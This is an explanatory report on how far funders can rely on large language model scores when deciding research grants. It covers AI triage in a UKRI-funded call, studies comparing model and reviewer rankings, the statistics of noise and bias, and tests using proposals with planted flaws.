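# How much weight AI assessments should carry in grant and allocation decisions, and what oversight they need

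## How are grants decided, and where does AI take part?

A research grant is money that a funder gives a researcher, usually through the researcher's university, for a project the researcher has proposed. Most public funders and many charities award grants by competition. They publish a call for applications, have experts score them, and fund the ones that do best. Some funders have begun to try using large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to assess applications. The term "AI assessment" covers any score, ranking, label (such as "reject") or written judgement that the model produces.

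A funder that receives an AI assessment needs to determine how much weight it deserves, based on whether the model or its track record gives good reason to change a decision. The funder also needs to determine whether an outsider, such as a rejected applicant or an auditor, could later check how the assessment was used. The answers may well differ between stages of grant review, because AI's role can range from matching proposals with reviewers to rejecting proposals outright.

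### One call, from eligibility to final payment

The University of Oxford's computer science department leads CRANE, a cyber security research network. The network has £6 million from the engineering council of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, according to the university's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK's cyber security research ecosystem* (2024). In June 2026 CRANE (2026) published a call for pilot projects. It had about £580,000 to spend and would pay at most £50,000 per project, enough for eleven projects of the largest size.

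Applicants first had to meet the eligibility rules. An applicant had to be a full member of CRANE, work at an organisation that can receive UKRI grants, and lead no more than one bid. The proposal had to keep to a word limit and arrive by 4pm on 31 July. Ordinary software can check most of this, and a language model can check some of the rest, such as whether a budget includes its justification. Mistakes are easy to correct because somebody can look up the fact. But the call also required that a project put cyber security "at its centre", which is a matter of judgement. A funder that uses a model to judge this during an eligibility check is already using it to assess the proposal.

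Next the funder needs to find reviewers. CRANE asked applicants to register by 13 July with their names, institutions and topic keywords to speed up the review. Software can match keywords like these against reviewers' publications and flag a reviewer who has written papers with the applicant. The software doesn't assess merit at this stage, but it still has some influence, because an unusual proposal sent to the wrong specialists may get poor scores from honest reviewers.

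Some funders triage applications to decide which ones get a full expert review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of AI triage at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain. In its call, CRANE mentioned AI only briefly. It told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that AI rejected half of the applications before any person had read them. Academics objected, and within ten days of that report CRANE had agreed to reassess all the applications, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

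The trouble with the call is that it can be read as permitting all this. The panel could still make the final ranking, but only of the applications that remained. No reviewer can be accountable for a review that nobody wrote. The AI's formal role was small, but its effective weight (how much it changed the outcome in practice) was as large as possible for the half of the applications it rejected.

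A false negative is an application that triage removes but the full process would have funded. Funders rarely see these, because a removed application never gets the review that would expose the mistake. CRANE's second look could expose some, if CRANE publishes how the rejected half fared.

The remaining applications go to outside experts. UKRI's *How we make decisions* sets out the usual procedure, in which these experts review each application against published criteria, mostly without comparing it with other applications, and the applicant can respond to their comments. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a 12-month project, with about £200,000 from UKRI, that tests an AI model as a third reviewer alongside two people. The project also tests a set of AI "agents" that each score a single criterion, such as originality.

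Models have become good at writing reviews. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three former journal editors assessed ten of the pairs and judged the AI review better 87 per cent of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers drafts of papers about research already done, whereas grant reviewers must judge research that has not been done. A reviewer can also write a sharp critique and give a bad score, so a model's skill at critiques is weak evidence that it can score well.

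Some reviewers seem to have used AI on their own initiative. In September 2026 the complaints committee of the Croatian Science Foundation said it had good grounds to suspect reviewers of using AI when writing reviews, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. The British *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* forbids reviewers to give review documents to any AI model.

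A panel then reads the application, the reviews and the applicant's response, and agrees a score. UKRI prefers to sort applications into three tiers. It funds the top tier first, the middle tier competes for what remains (sometimes by lottery), and the bottom tier gets nothing. Where tiers are impractical, UKRI ranks the applications and funds them in order until the budget runs out. Near that cutoff, called the funding line, a tiny difference in score can decide whether an application is funded.

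At this stage a model can summarise the reviews and point out where they conflict. Summarising carries risks, as scoring does, because panellists with forty files to get through may read the summaries and only skim the reviews, in which case the panel won't discuss whatever the summaries leave out. Panels also make choices that scores for individual proposals can't settle. CRANE's panel had to consider the balance of topics across its awards, and could break a tie in favour of an early-career researcher.

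Before awarding grants, the US Department of Transportation uses AI tools to check whether the lead researchers on promising bids have links to the Chinese Communist Party leadership or to Russian oligarchs, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*, which relays a report by Nextgov/FCW. This screening is not listed in the department's latest public inventory of its AI uses, so an applicant who lost a grant because of it would probably not have known to ask about it.

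Funders can also use AI to monitor grants after the award. CRANE requires a short monthly update and a final report, and it withholds the last quarterly payment until the agreed outputs arrive. A model could compare such reports with what the applicant promised. It could also flag existing awards for cancellation, as US officials have done with humanities grants. A researcher whose grant is flagged may already have hired staff and started work, and the model may flag it for a feature that has nothing to do with merit.

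### Reliability, validity and rank correlation

Most of these roles involve a judgement, and the obvious way to test a judgement is to see whether someone else agrees with it. To see how much that test can establish, suppose a funder has five applications and money for two. Suppose also that we know the applications' true order of merit, which no real funder does.

| Application | True merit | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 |
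|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| D | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| E | 5th | 4th | 4th |

Rank correlation measures how similarly two assessors order the same applications. It runs from -1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The usual version, Spearman's, squares the difference between each application's two ranks and adds up the squares. With five applications and no ties, the correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of that sum.

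The two assessors' rankings differ by one place on A and one place on C, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation between the rankings is 0.9. When each ranking is compared with true merit, the squared differences add up to 20 for Assessor 1, which gives a correlation of 0, and 24 for Assessor 2, which gives -0.2.

The pair look highly reliable, meaning that repeated or separate assessments of the same application agree closely. But their assessments have no validity, because they don't track the merit they are supposed to measure. Whichever of the pair the funder follows, D gets a grant and B, the second-best application, comes last.

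*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a plausible case in which two competent assessors make the same mistake. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers and no established dataset. Another proposes to study a widely used English-language system and has data and early results ready. Every member of a panel could reasonably find the second project more feasible. But if panels keep favoring readiness, the small language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does illustrate why a third assessor with the same preference for readiness would increase agreement without making the assessment more accurate.

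The arithmetic is the same whether the assessors are two professors, two language models or one of each. This matters because true merit is unknown in real competitions. The nearest substitute is usually expert opinion, and experts agree only weakly with one another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared model scores with expert scores on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average rank correlation between individual reviewers was 0.24. The best model, a fairly small one that anyone can download, reached 0.19 with individual reviewers. For comparison, an assessor who ranked the five applications above in the order D, A, C, B, E would have a correlation of 0.3 with true merit, slightly higher than the average between reviewers in the study.

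Panel members agreed more with each other, at 0.38. But panellists normally read the same reviews before they score, which would pull their scores together whether or not the reviews were right. Asking reviewers to talk doesn't always help either. In the Croatian competition, the foundation had reviewers reconcile scores that were far apart, but srednja.hr reports that average scores sometimes still differed by six points or more.

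Reliability still matters, because a score that changes every time the model assesses the same text cannot measure merit very well. But a consistent score may be measuring something other than merit.

### Why funders are interested now

The main reason is the growing number of applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports an analysis in which applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, and 2025. The increases varied widely. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and 142 per cent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

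Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the analysis, suspect that AI explains a good part of the rise but cannot yet say how much. Other causes certainly contribute. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, up 60 per cent in a year, but it had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorates to anyone up to ten years past. About one applicant in twenty would win under the smaller planned budget, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*.

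AI agents may make matters worse. Rees distinguishes tools that help a researcher polish a bid from agents that write and submit one. He says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* that with agents, the marginal cost of an application "falls to zero".

Accounts differ on the quality of the extra applications. Rees and Wilsdon's figures show that 5 per cent of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2018. ERR News reports that Mari Moora, who oversees research at Estonia's University of Tartu and has sat on an ERC panel, saw no such improvement. She guessed that AI had written some 60 per cent of the text, and she found that material dull and short of original ideas. This is one panellist's unchecked impression, but both accounts can be true. If AI helps applicants present weak ideas passably,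 fewer applications fail outright even though the ideas are no better, and a quick first sort becomes harder for both people and models.

Reviewers are also tired, and their workload is growing. ERR Novaator's *Teadlaskonna kriitikatorm tõmbas Euroopa tippgrantide reformile pidurit* reports that Moora read about 20 applications in the first round when she joined her panel in 2020 and 40 this year. The Estonian Research Council uses three reviewers for every project, which its director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, says takes an enormous amount of resources, according to ERR Novaator's *Euroopa tippgrantide sõel tiheneb, Eesti kaalub teadlastele lisatuge*. Each time a specialist declines an invitation, the funder has to make more requests from the same short list of names, so an AI model that is always available is appealing.

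### UKRI's eight measures and the Estonian test

UKRI wants to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, recalls that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target. In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to meet it, starting in October.

Most of UKRI's planned changes have little to do with AI. UKRI will limit the number of applications to some popular calls and put its money for government priorities into larger, longer awards. Programme directors will get more freedom to choose how to assess a call, and UKRI will trial weighting several criteria against each other. It will use interviews to verify the riskier awards. More calls will use distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's bids. UKRI will also test having its own staff triage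 applications and reject some before peer review.

The eighth measure is AI-assisted assessment, which UKRI promises only to explore. It will start with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. UKRI had already opened the data behind up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who study AI in peer review, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

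Testing a model on past applications is a sensible way to begin, because no applicant can lose a grant by it and UKRI holds the rejected applications as well as the successful ones. But the test compares the model with past panel decisions, so a model that matches them closely may have learned to make the same mistakes, like the second assessor in the example. Where the model and the panel differ, the comparison alone cannot show which was right. The test also relies on applications by researchers who did not expect a model to judge them, as future applicants will.

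The Estonian Research Council is trying much the same thing on a smaller scale. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, Tõnnisson described the work in November 2026 as a trial run for an experiment that compares AI assessments with experts' existing evaluations of the same projects. The council included only projects whose teams had not objected. It considered building its own system but found that tools made specially for Estonia did considerably worse than large language models, so it uses those models in closed environments.

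Moora says she does not oppose the use of AI, but she had questions for the council. Its letter to researchers did not explain what the AI would do or what criteria the council would use to judge the results. She asked how anyone could challenge a funding decision that rested partly on an AI's output, given that human experts declare conflicts of interest and put their reputations at risk. She also worried that unconventional ideas would fare worse and that researchers would start writing for the algorithm.

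Tõnnisson replied that the experiment should examine the risk to original ideas. Old applications can help with that if the council looks at the unusual ones separately, but they can't show how researchers will write once they know a model will read their applications. The council hopes to draw its first conclusions before Christmas, and ERR's *Prorektor* reports that the council has not yet decided anything about using AI in real competitions.

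## How closely do AI scores match expert judgement?

UKRI and the Estonian Research Council want to know whether a model would have reached the same conclusions as their experts. Thelwall and colleagues tested this on 2,267 UKRI applications in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. Their best model agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.19 against 0.24). Whether that is a good result depends on how the researchers made the comparison and how closely anyone could match reviewers who agree so little among themselves.

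### The UK comparison

The applications came from four calls in 2023. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran two of them, and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) ran the others. UKRI kept the applications on a secure system with no internet access, so the researchers could not use a commercial service such as ChatGPT. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Four were different sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, are "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

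The researchers gave each model UKRI's published criteria and asked it to score every application. A model can score the same text differently each time, so they asked several times and averaged the scores. They wrote a long and a short set of instructions, each with five wordings of the request. This produced ten scores per application from the Gemma models and five from the reasoning models, which were too slow to run all ten. The models' scores were higher than the reviewers' and varied less, so the researchers compared only rankings.

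The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, did best. Its rank correlation with the average reviewer score was 0.26.

The fair comparison is between the model's 0.19 and the reviewers' 0.24. The model fell short in all four calls, by amounts ranging from 0.02 in one ESRC call to 0.10 in one EPSRC call. The 0.26 does not show that the model outperformed a reviewer, because it is a correlation with the average of several reviewers. An average is easier to match than a single score because some of the reviewers' individual quirks cancel out.

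The gap was much wider with the panel. The model's correlation with individual panellists averaged 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. In one ESRC call, the model's correlation was close to zero for two of the three sets of panellists' scores. Some of this gap has little to do with the model's judgement, since the panellists had read the reviews and the model had not. Only shortlisted applications reached the panel, so the model also had to rank applications that reviewers already thought were good, and similar applications are harder to rank. That should have lowered agreement among the panellists too, which suggests that reading the same reviews made their scores much more alike.

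The researchers also calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of application pairs that the model and the reviewers' average put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the best model, tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. Ignoring ties, the share in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a funder who used the model to choose between two applications would pick the reviewers' favourite 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

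Those percentages cover all pairs, including many in which one application is plainly weaker and a funder rarely needs help. Near the funding line, applications are closer in quality, so the model's advantage over a coin flip is probably smaller.

### Would fuller texts or stronger models help?

Thelwall and colleagues consider their figures conservative because they had only two sections of each application, covering the project's vision and approach. They still asked the models to judge the team's ability, the ethics, the data management and the costs. The reviewers had information on all of these.

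More text doesn't always help, though. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested similar models on 142 fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. Thelwall also worked on the UK study. They translated the applications into English, removed personal information, and asked each model five times for scores on the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model again did best, with a correlation of 0.33 when it read only the title and summary, but this fell to 0.24 when it also read the full text.

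With so few applications, this drop could be chance, and across all the models neither kind of input was clearly better. It is still odd, because an expert would expect to judge better after reading the proposals than after reading only the summaries. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" rather than evaluations. For example, a model may have learned which topics and methods reviewers in a field tend to like, and a summary is enough to show an application's topic and methods.

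The missing UK sections differ slightly because a section on the team adds new information, not just more detail about the same idea. Sandström and Thelwall suspect that such information mattered in Sweden, where reviewers in a small research community may have known a lot about the applicants. When two Swedish panels scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, about twice the model's best correlation. But only 26 proposals had two panel scores, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

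A stronger model might also do better. Both studies used mid-sized models, since funders must keep applications confidential and few could afford to run the largest models themselves. The smallest Gemma model did much worse than the largest. But two slightly larger reasoning models in the UK study did worse than the best Gemma model, and in Sweden a DeepSeek model with more than 70 billion parameters did not beat it either. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier work in which mid-sized models did nearly as well as large commercial ones, but that work concerned journal articles. These results are only weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, so a funder that wants to use one would have to test it on its own past applications.

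One study of a commercial model, *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), reports far higher correlations. It examined the two-page proposals that scientists submit for time on neutron-beam instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The researchers showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash every pair of proposals in a round and asked which was better, rather than asking it for scores. A round of 40 proposals requires 780 comparisons.

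The researchers turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength *s* and assumes that proposal *i* beats proposal *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). A proposal of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the actual results. At the researchers' prices, ranking thirty proposals costs about $2, while one human review of each would cost about $1,650.

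The correlation between the AI and human rankings varied from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds and was typically around 0.6. Models may be better at comparing proposals than at scoring them, but the way Ding and colleagues handled ties makes this hard to judge. When human reviewers gave two proposals the same score, the researchers put them in the order the AI preferred, and they broke the AI's ties with the human scores. Every tie therefore pushes the correlation up. In the extreme case, if reviewers gave every proposal the same score, they would have expressed no preference, but the correlation would be a perfect 1. The researchers also report correlations of at least 0.5 after dropping the tenth of proposals on which AI and humans disagreed most, but dropping the worst disagreements would improve any correlation.

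### How well do experts agree with each other?

Any of these figures could be low because the model is poor or because the experts disagree with each other. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

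*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent in their own scoring, but reviewers differed over how bad a score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but different panels still disagreed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. High agreement among people who have talked or read the same reviews, like the UK panellists, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

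The NIH experiment is limited because all 25 applications had won funding. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) define the reliability of reviews as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If the applications are all about equally good, reviewers have few differences to detect, and reliability falls towards zero however careful the reviewers are. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability of a single review was 0.34. When the researchers kept only the best-scoring two-thirds, their estimate dropped to zero.

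Reviewers can roughly tell strong applications from weak ones, but a funder with little money has to choose among the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016), Stephen Gallo and colleagues counted how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best-scoring ones. Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted only a narrow band of scores as fundable. Even so, a model could correlate fairly well with reviewers' scores across a whole funding call by recognising weak applications, yet give no useful guidance on which strong ones to fund.

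The UK reviewers' 0.24 is an ordinary level of agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-review reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. At those levels, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Some funders report high agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) found that reviewers' scores in the EU programme were generally very close, and suggests that this was partly because the proposals were of high quality. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal high marks will have similar scores even if they would rank the proposals quite differently.

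Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15 per cent more than average, the opposite of what they had expected. Choosing better experts may therefore not give AI scores a steadier target to match. The study also found that habitually harsh or lenient reviewers account for very little of the disagreement. Most of it comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications.

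Some of this disagreement is legitimate. One reviewer may value originality where another values a plan that is certain to work, and in a field with rival schools of thought, a proposal's score can depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. More careful reading wouldn't remove these differences, so there is no single right score for a model to match, and its scores can only be compared with the average from the experts the funder happened to ask.

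### The highest correlation a model could reach

If that average is the target, even a perfect assessor would miss it fairly often. If each reviewer's score is the application's true merit plus an error, and different reviewers' errors are independent, then merit is the only thing their scores have in common. A correlation of 0.24 between reviewers therefore means that merit accounts for 24% of the variance in scores, a measure of their spread, and error accounts for the other 76%.

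Averaging three reviewers' scores leaves the variance due to merit at 0.24, but independent errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to a third of 0.76, or about 0.25. The average has a variance of about 0.49, and merit makes up about 49 per cent of it. The correlation between merit and the average is the square root of that share, about 0.70, which is what an assessor who knew the exact merit of every application would score in this test.

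Under the same assumptions, one more reviewer's scores would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of three others (0.24 divided by 0.70). By the same calculation, a model with a correlation of 0.19 with single reviewers would reach about 0.27 with the average of three, close to the UK study's figure of 0.26.

| Assessor | Correlation with the average of three reviewers | How often it picks their favourite of two |
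|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| Best model in the UK study | 0.26 | 57–61% |
| One more reviewer | 0.34 | about 61% |
| Perfect assessor | 0.70 | about 75% |

The last two rows are calculations, and their percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve. The comparison is approximate because the number of reviewers per application varied in the UK study. On these assumptions, the model does better than the 0.26 alone suggests. Its ranking correlates with true merit at a little under 0.4, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer and 0.70 for the average of three. These figures don't support replacing all three reviewers, but they do support the suggestion by Thelwall and colleagues that a model might stand in for one reviewer at the first stage, though it would be a slightly weak one.

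This reasoning assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and they may not be. Suppose that only half of what reviewers have in common is merit, and the other half is a shared liking for fashionable topics. Their scores would still correlate at 0.24, so the data would look the same. But a perfect judge of merit would reach only 0.49, as would a model that detects only fashionable topics. A model that responds equally to merit and fashion would reach 0.70.

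*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) uses the level of agreement between raters to estimate the minimum rate at which a selection procedure picks the wrong candidates. The actual rate may be higher, because raters who make the same mistake still agree with each other.

### Is matching the experts the right test?

The reviewers of the Swedish applications shared a mistake. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed the same 1994 competition in 1997 and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias. Since Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information, some of the mismatch between their models and the reviewers may reflect the reviewers' bias rather than the models' errors, but a correlation can't show how much.

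Agreement with experts still has some value. Reviewers know their fields, and most of their agreement with each other presumably doesn't come from prejudice. If a model's ranking bore no relation to theirs, a funder would need very good evidence of another kind before giving it any weight. But once a model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, a higher correlation may only mean that it has learned their tastes.

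AI scores can also be checked against which projects later succeed. Ding and colleagues tried this with the papers that came out of accepted proposals. On their measure, a ranking unrelated to publications scores about 0.5, and one that puts productive proposals near the top scores higher. On one instrument the AI ranking scored 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47. On another they scored 0.54 and 0.51, a difference well within the variation between rounds. The researchers correctly conclude that the AI was no worse than the reviewers at spotting proposals that would lead to publications, but on these figures neither was clearly better than chance.

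Human reviewers have done poorly on this kind of test elsewhere, as in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). But counting papers is a crude measure of success. It rewards safe projects that are sure to produce something, and it penalises good ideas that fail for unforeseeable reasons, such as a vaccine's unexpected side effects. A few projects also produce most of the important discoveries, so a small sample may include none of those projects.

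A better version of the test would measure how much the assessment adds to a prediction based on the applicant's record. Researchers with strong records tend to keep producing strong work, so a reviewer or a model could appear to predict success merely by favouring them. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, presents a study in which Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether NIH review scores predict later success beyond what the applicant's past accomplishments predict. A funder could test AI scores in the same way.

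The most serious difficulty is that rejected projects usually have no results, so if a model gave a high score to an application that the panel turned down, nobody finds out whether the model was right. Funders that use a lottery for their middle tier, as UKRI sometimes does, can partly get around this. Because winners in that tier are drawn at random, a funder could score all the entrants with a model beforehand, hide the scores from everyone involved, and check some years later whether the winners with higher scores had done better. The test would cover only middle-ranked applications, but those are where a second opinion is most useful to a panel.

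## Does consistency make an AI assessment trustworthy?

When reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.24, an applicant's chances depend heavily on which reviewers the funder happens to find. A model that assessed every application in the same way would remove that luck, even if its assessments of merit were no more accurate than a typical reviewer's.

### The case against noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that should ideally be identical. They write that it can create "rampant injustice, high economic costs, and errors of many kinds" (quoted by Econlib).

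The injustice is easiest to see in court. A University of Chicago podcast about the book describes a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. Rejecting applicants because they drew harsh reviewers is as hard to defend as giving defendants long sentences because they drew harsh judges.

Inconsistency between reviewers does harm because opposite mistakes don't cancel out. If one generous reviewer gets a weak project funded and one harsh reviewer sinks a strong project, the funder has wasted a grant and lost a good project, even though its reviewers were right on average. Organisations also tend to underestimate the problem. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman discusses an insurer whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent on the same case,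 when the actual figure was about 55 per cent.

UKRI sometimes holds a lottery among middle-tier applications, and few people would call that unfair, because everyone in the draw has the same odds and knows that luck will decide. Luck in which reviewers an application gets is different, because the funder presents the result as a judgement of merit.

Some variation is desirable. Kahneman says in the same interview that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that a team of people with different expertise should reflect different sides of a problem. Grant reviewers are partly such a team because, as Sandström and Thelwall point out, much of their disagreement comes from weighing the criteria differently. A funder therefore has more reason to want consistent decisions than identical reviews. Replacing three such reviewers with one consistent model would remove some bad luck, but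 also some points of view.

### Reruns, rewording and equal standards

On the podcast, Sunstein said that algorithms "spit out the same answer every time", though he added that they might still be biased. He was right about a fixed scoring formula, but a language model normally picks its words partly at random. A funder can turn off most of this randomness, but it then sees only one answer and doesn't learn how different the others would have been.

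Consistency can mean that a model gives the same score when it rereads an application or when the funder rewords the prompt, or that it holds every applicant to the same standard. A model can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

An AI model's scores for the same proposal can vary a great deal between runs. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight OpenAI model repeatedly score engineering proposals on UKRI's six-point scale. When the model read each proposal in one go, its scores for the same text had a variance of 0.80, or a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 0.9 points. That is about as much as human reviewers' scores varied across a whole funding call in the UK study of 2,267 applications, where scores for hundreds of different applications had a standard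 deviation of just over 0.8.

Averaging several runs reduces this variation and, as Thelwall and colleagues explain, recovers some information. If a model gives a proposal a 4 four times and a 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests that the proposal may be slightly better than a 4.

Rewording the instructions can shift all the scores at once. In one ESRC call in the UK study, the best model's average score was 4.82 with the long instructions and 4.41 with the short ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, a funder that rejected everything below 4.5 would have rejected about one application in seven with the long instructions and more than half with the short ones. Ranking the applications avoids most of this problem, as long as the funder uses the same instructions for every application.

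Neither check shows whether the model treats applicants equally. It might, for instance, give higher scores to text written by a related model. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tested for this bias with proposals written by AI systems. The bias was negligible in a mid-sized Qwen model and stronger in a larger Claude model. If it carried over to real bids, an applicant who used the same company's model as the funder would have an advantage, and rerunning the assessment would not reveal it.

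A ranking can be consistent without being fair. For example, a funder that ranked applications alphabetically by title would get the same result on every rerun, however the instructions were worded, but the order would not reflect the applications' merit.

### Bias and variance

The error in a score is the difference between the score and the application's true merit. If an assessor could judge the same application many times, the average error would be the bias, and the spread of the scores around their own average would be the variance. Each error is then the bias plus a random deviation. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared, and a cross term that averages to zero because the deviations do. So:

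Mean squared error = bias² + variance

Kahneman calls this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it shows that noise and bias contribute to error in the same way. A funder can reduce its error by reducing either one, but removing all the noise would still leave the error from bias.

Suppose three reviewers have no shared bias and each reviewer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The variance is 0.81 for one reviewer and 0.27 for the average of all three. Now suppose a model's random errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but it scores proposals about languages with few speakers 0.6 points too low.

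| Assessor of a small-language proposal | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three reviewers | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Model, one run | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Model, average of ten runs | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.361 |

The model is nine times as consistent as any of the reviewers, but its error on these proposals is larger than that of the three reviewers together. Averaging ten runs of the model barely reduces this error, because averaging only reduces the variance, which was already tiny.

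The gap between 0.27 and 0.37 matters a lot near the funding line. If a small-language proposal deserves to finish 0.3 points above the line and the errors follow a bell curve, the three reviewers will put it above the line about 72 per cent of the time. The model will typically score it 0.3 points below the line, and will put it above the line about once in 700 times.

A funder that looks only at the average error could easily miss this. If small-language proposals make up a tenth of the applications and the model has no bias against the rest, its mean squared error over the whole call is about 0.05, far lower than the reviewers' 0.27. The funder would then have a good statistical case for adopting the model, even though deserving small-language proposals would almost never be funded.

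A bias that affects every proposal equally does no such harm. A model that scores every proposal half a point too high still ranks them correctly. The harmful biases affect some proposals more than others.

Real reviewers share biases too, as the Swedish ones did against women, so the example favors the reviewers. If these three also scored small-language proposals 0.6 points too low, their error would be 0.63, and the model would be more accurate. Whether a funder gains from consistency therefore depends on how the model's biases compare with the reviewers', which the funder can't learn by measuring the model's noise.

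### Proposals with planted flaws

Researchers can look for biases without knowing a proposal's true merit by damaging it in a known way and checking whether the model detects the damage. Thorne and colleagues did this with six real EPSRC proposals from one computer science department. They devised 42 changes, each meant to make a proposal worse in one of six respects. For example, they removed the justification for costs, took out key staff, or replaced exact numbers with words like "many" and "several".

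The model reviewed the proposals in three set-ups. In the simplest, it read the whole proposal at once. In the second, it reviewed groups of related sections separately. In the third, a "council", it played five reviewers, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who ranked one another's reviews before a "chair" merged them. Three other AI models then decided by majority whether each review had criticised the planted flaw. A person also checked a sample of 50, and two of the three models matched the person every time.

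The reviews caught only 21 per cent of the flaws. The rates below are calculated from the researchers' counts, with each partial detection counted as half.

| Planted flaw | Whole proposal | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
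| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

All three set-ups missed most of the clarity flaws. None ever detected the removal of acronym explanations or of words that link sentences. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models fill such gaps from context instead of treating them as faults. Human reviewers had complained about unexplained acronyms in parts of the original proposals, so their standards differ from the models'.

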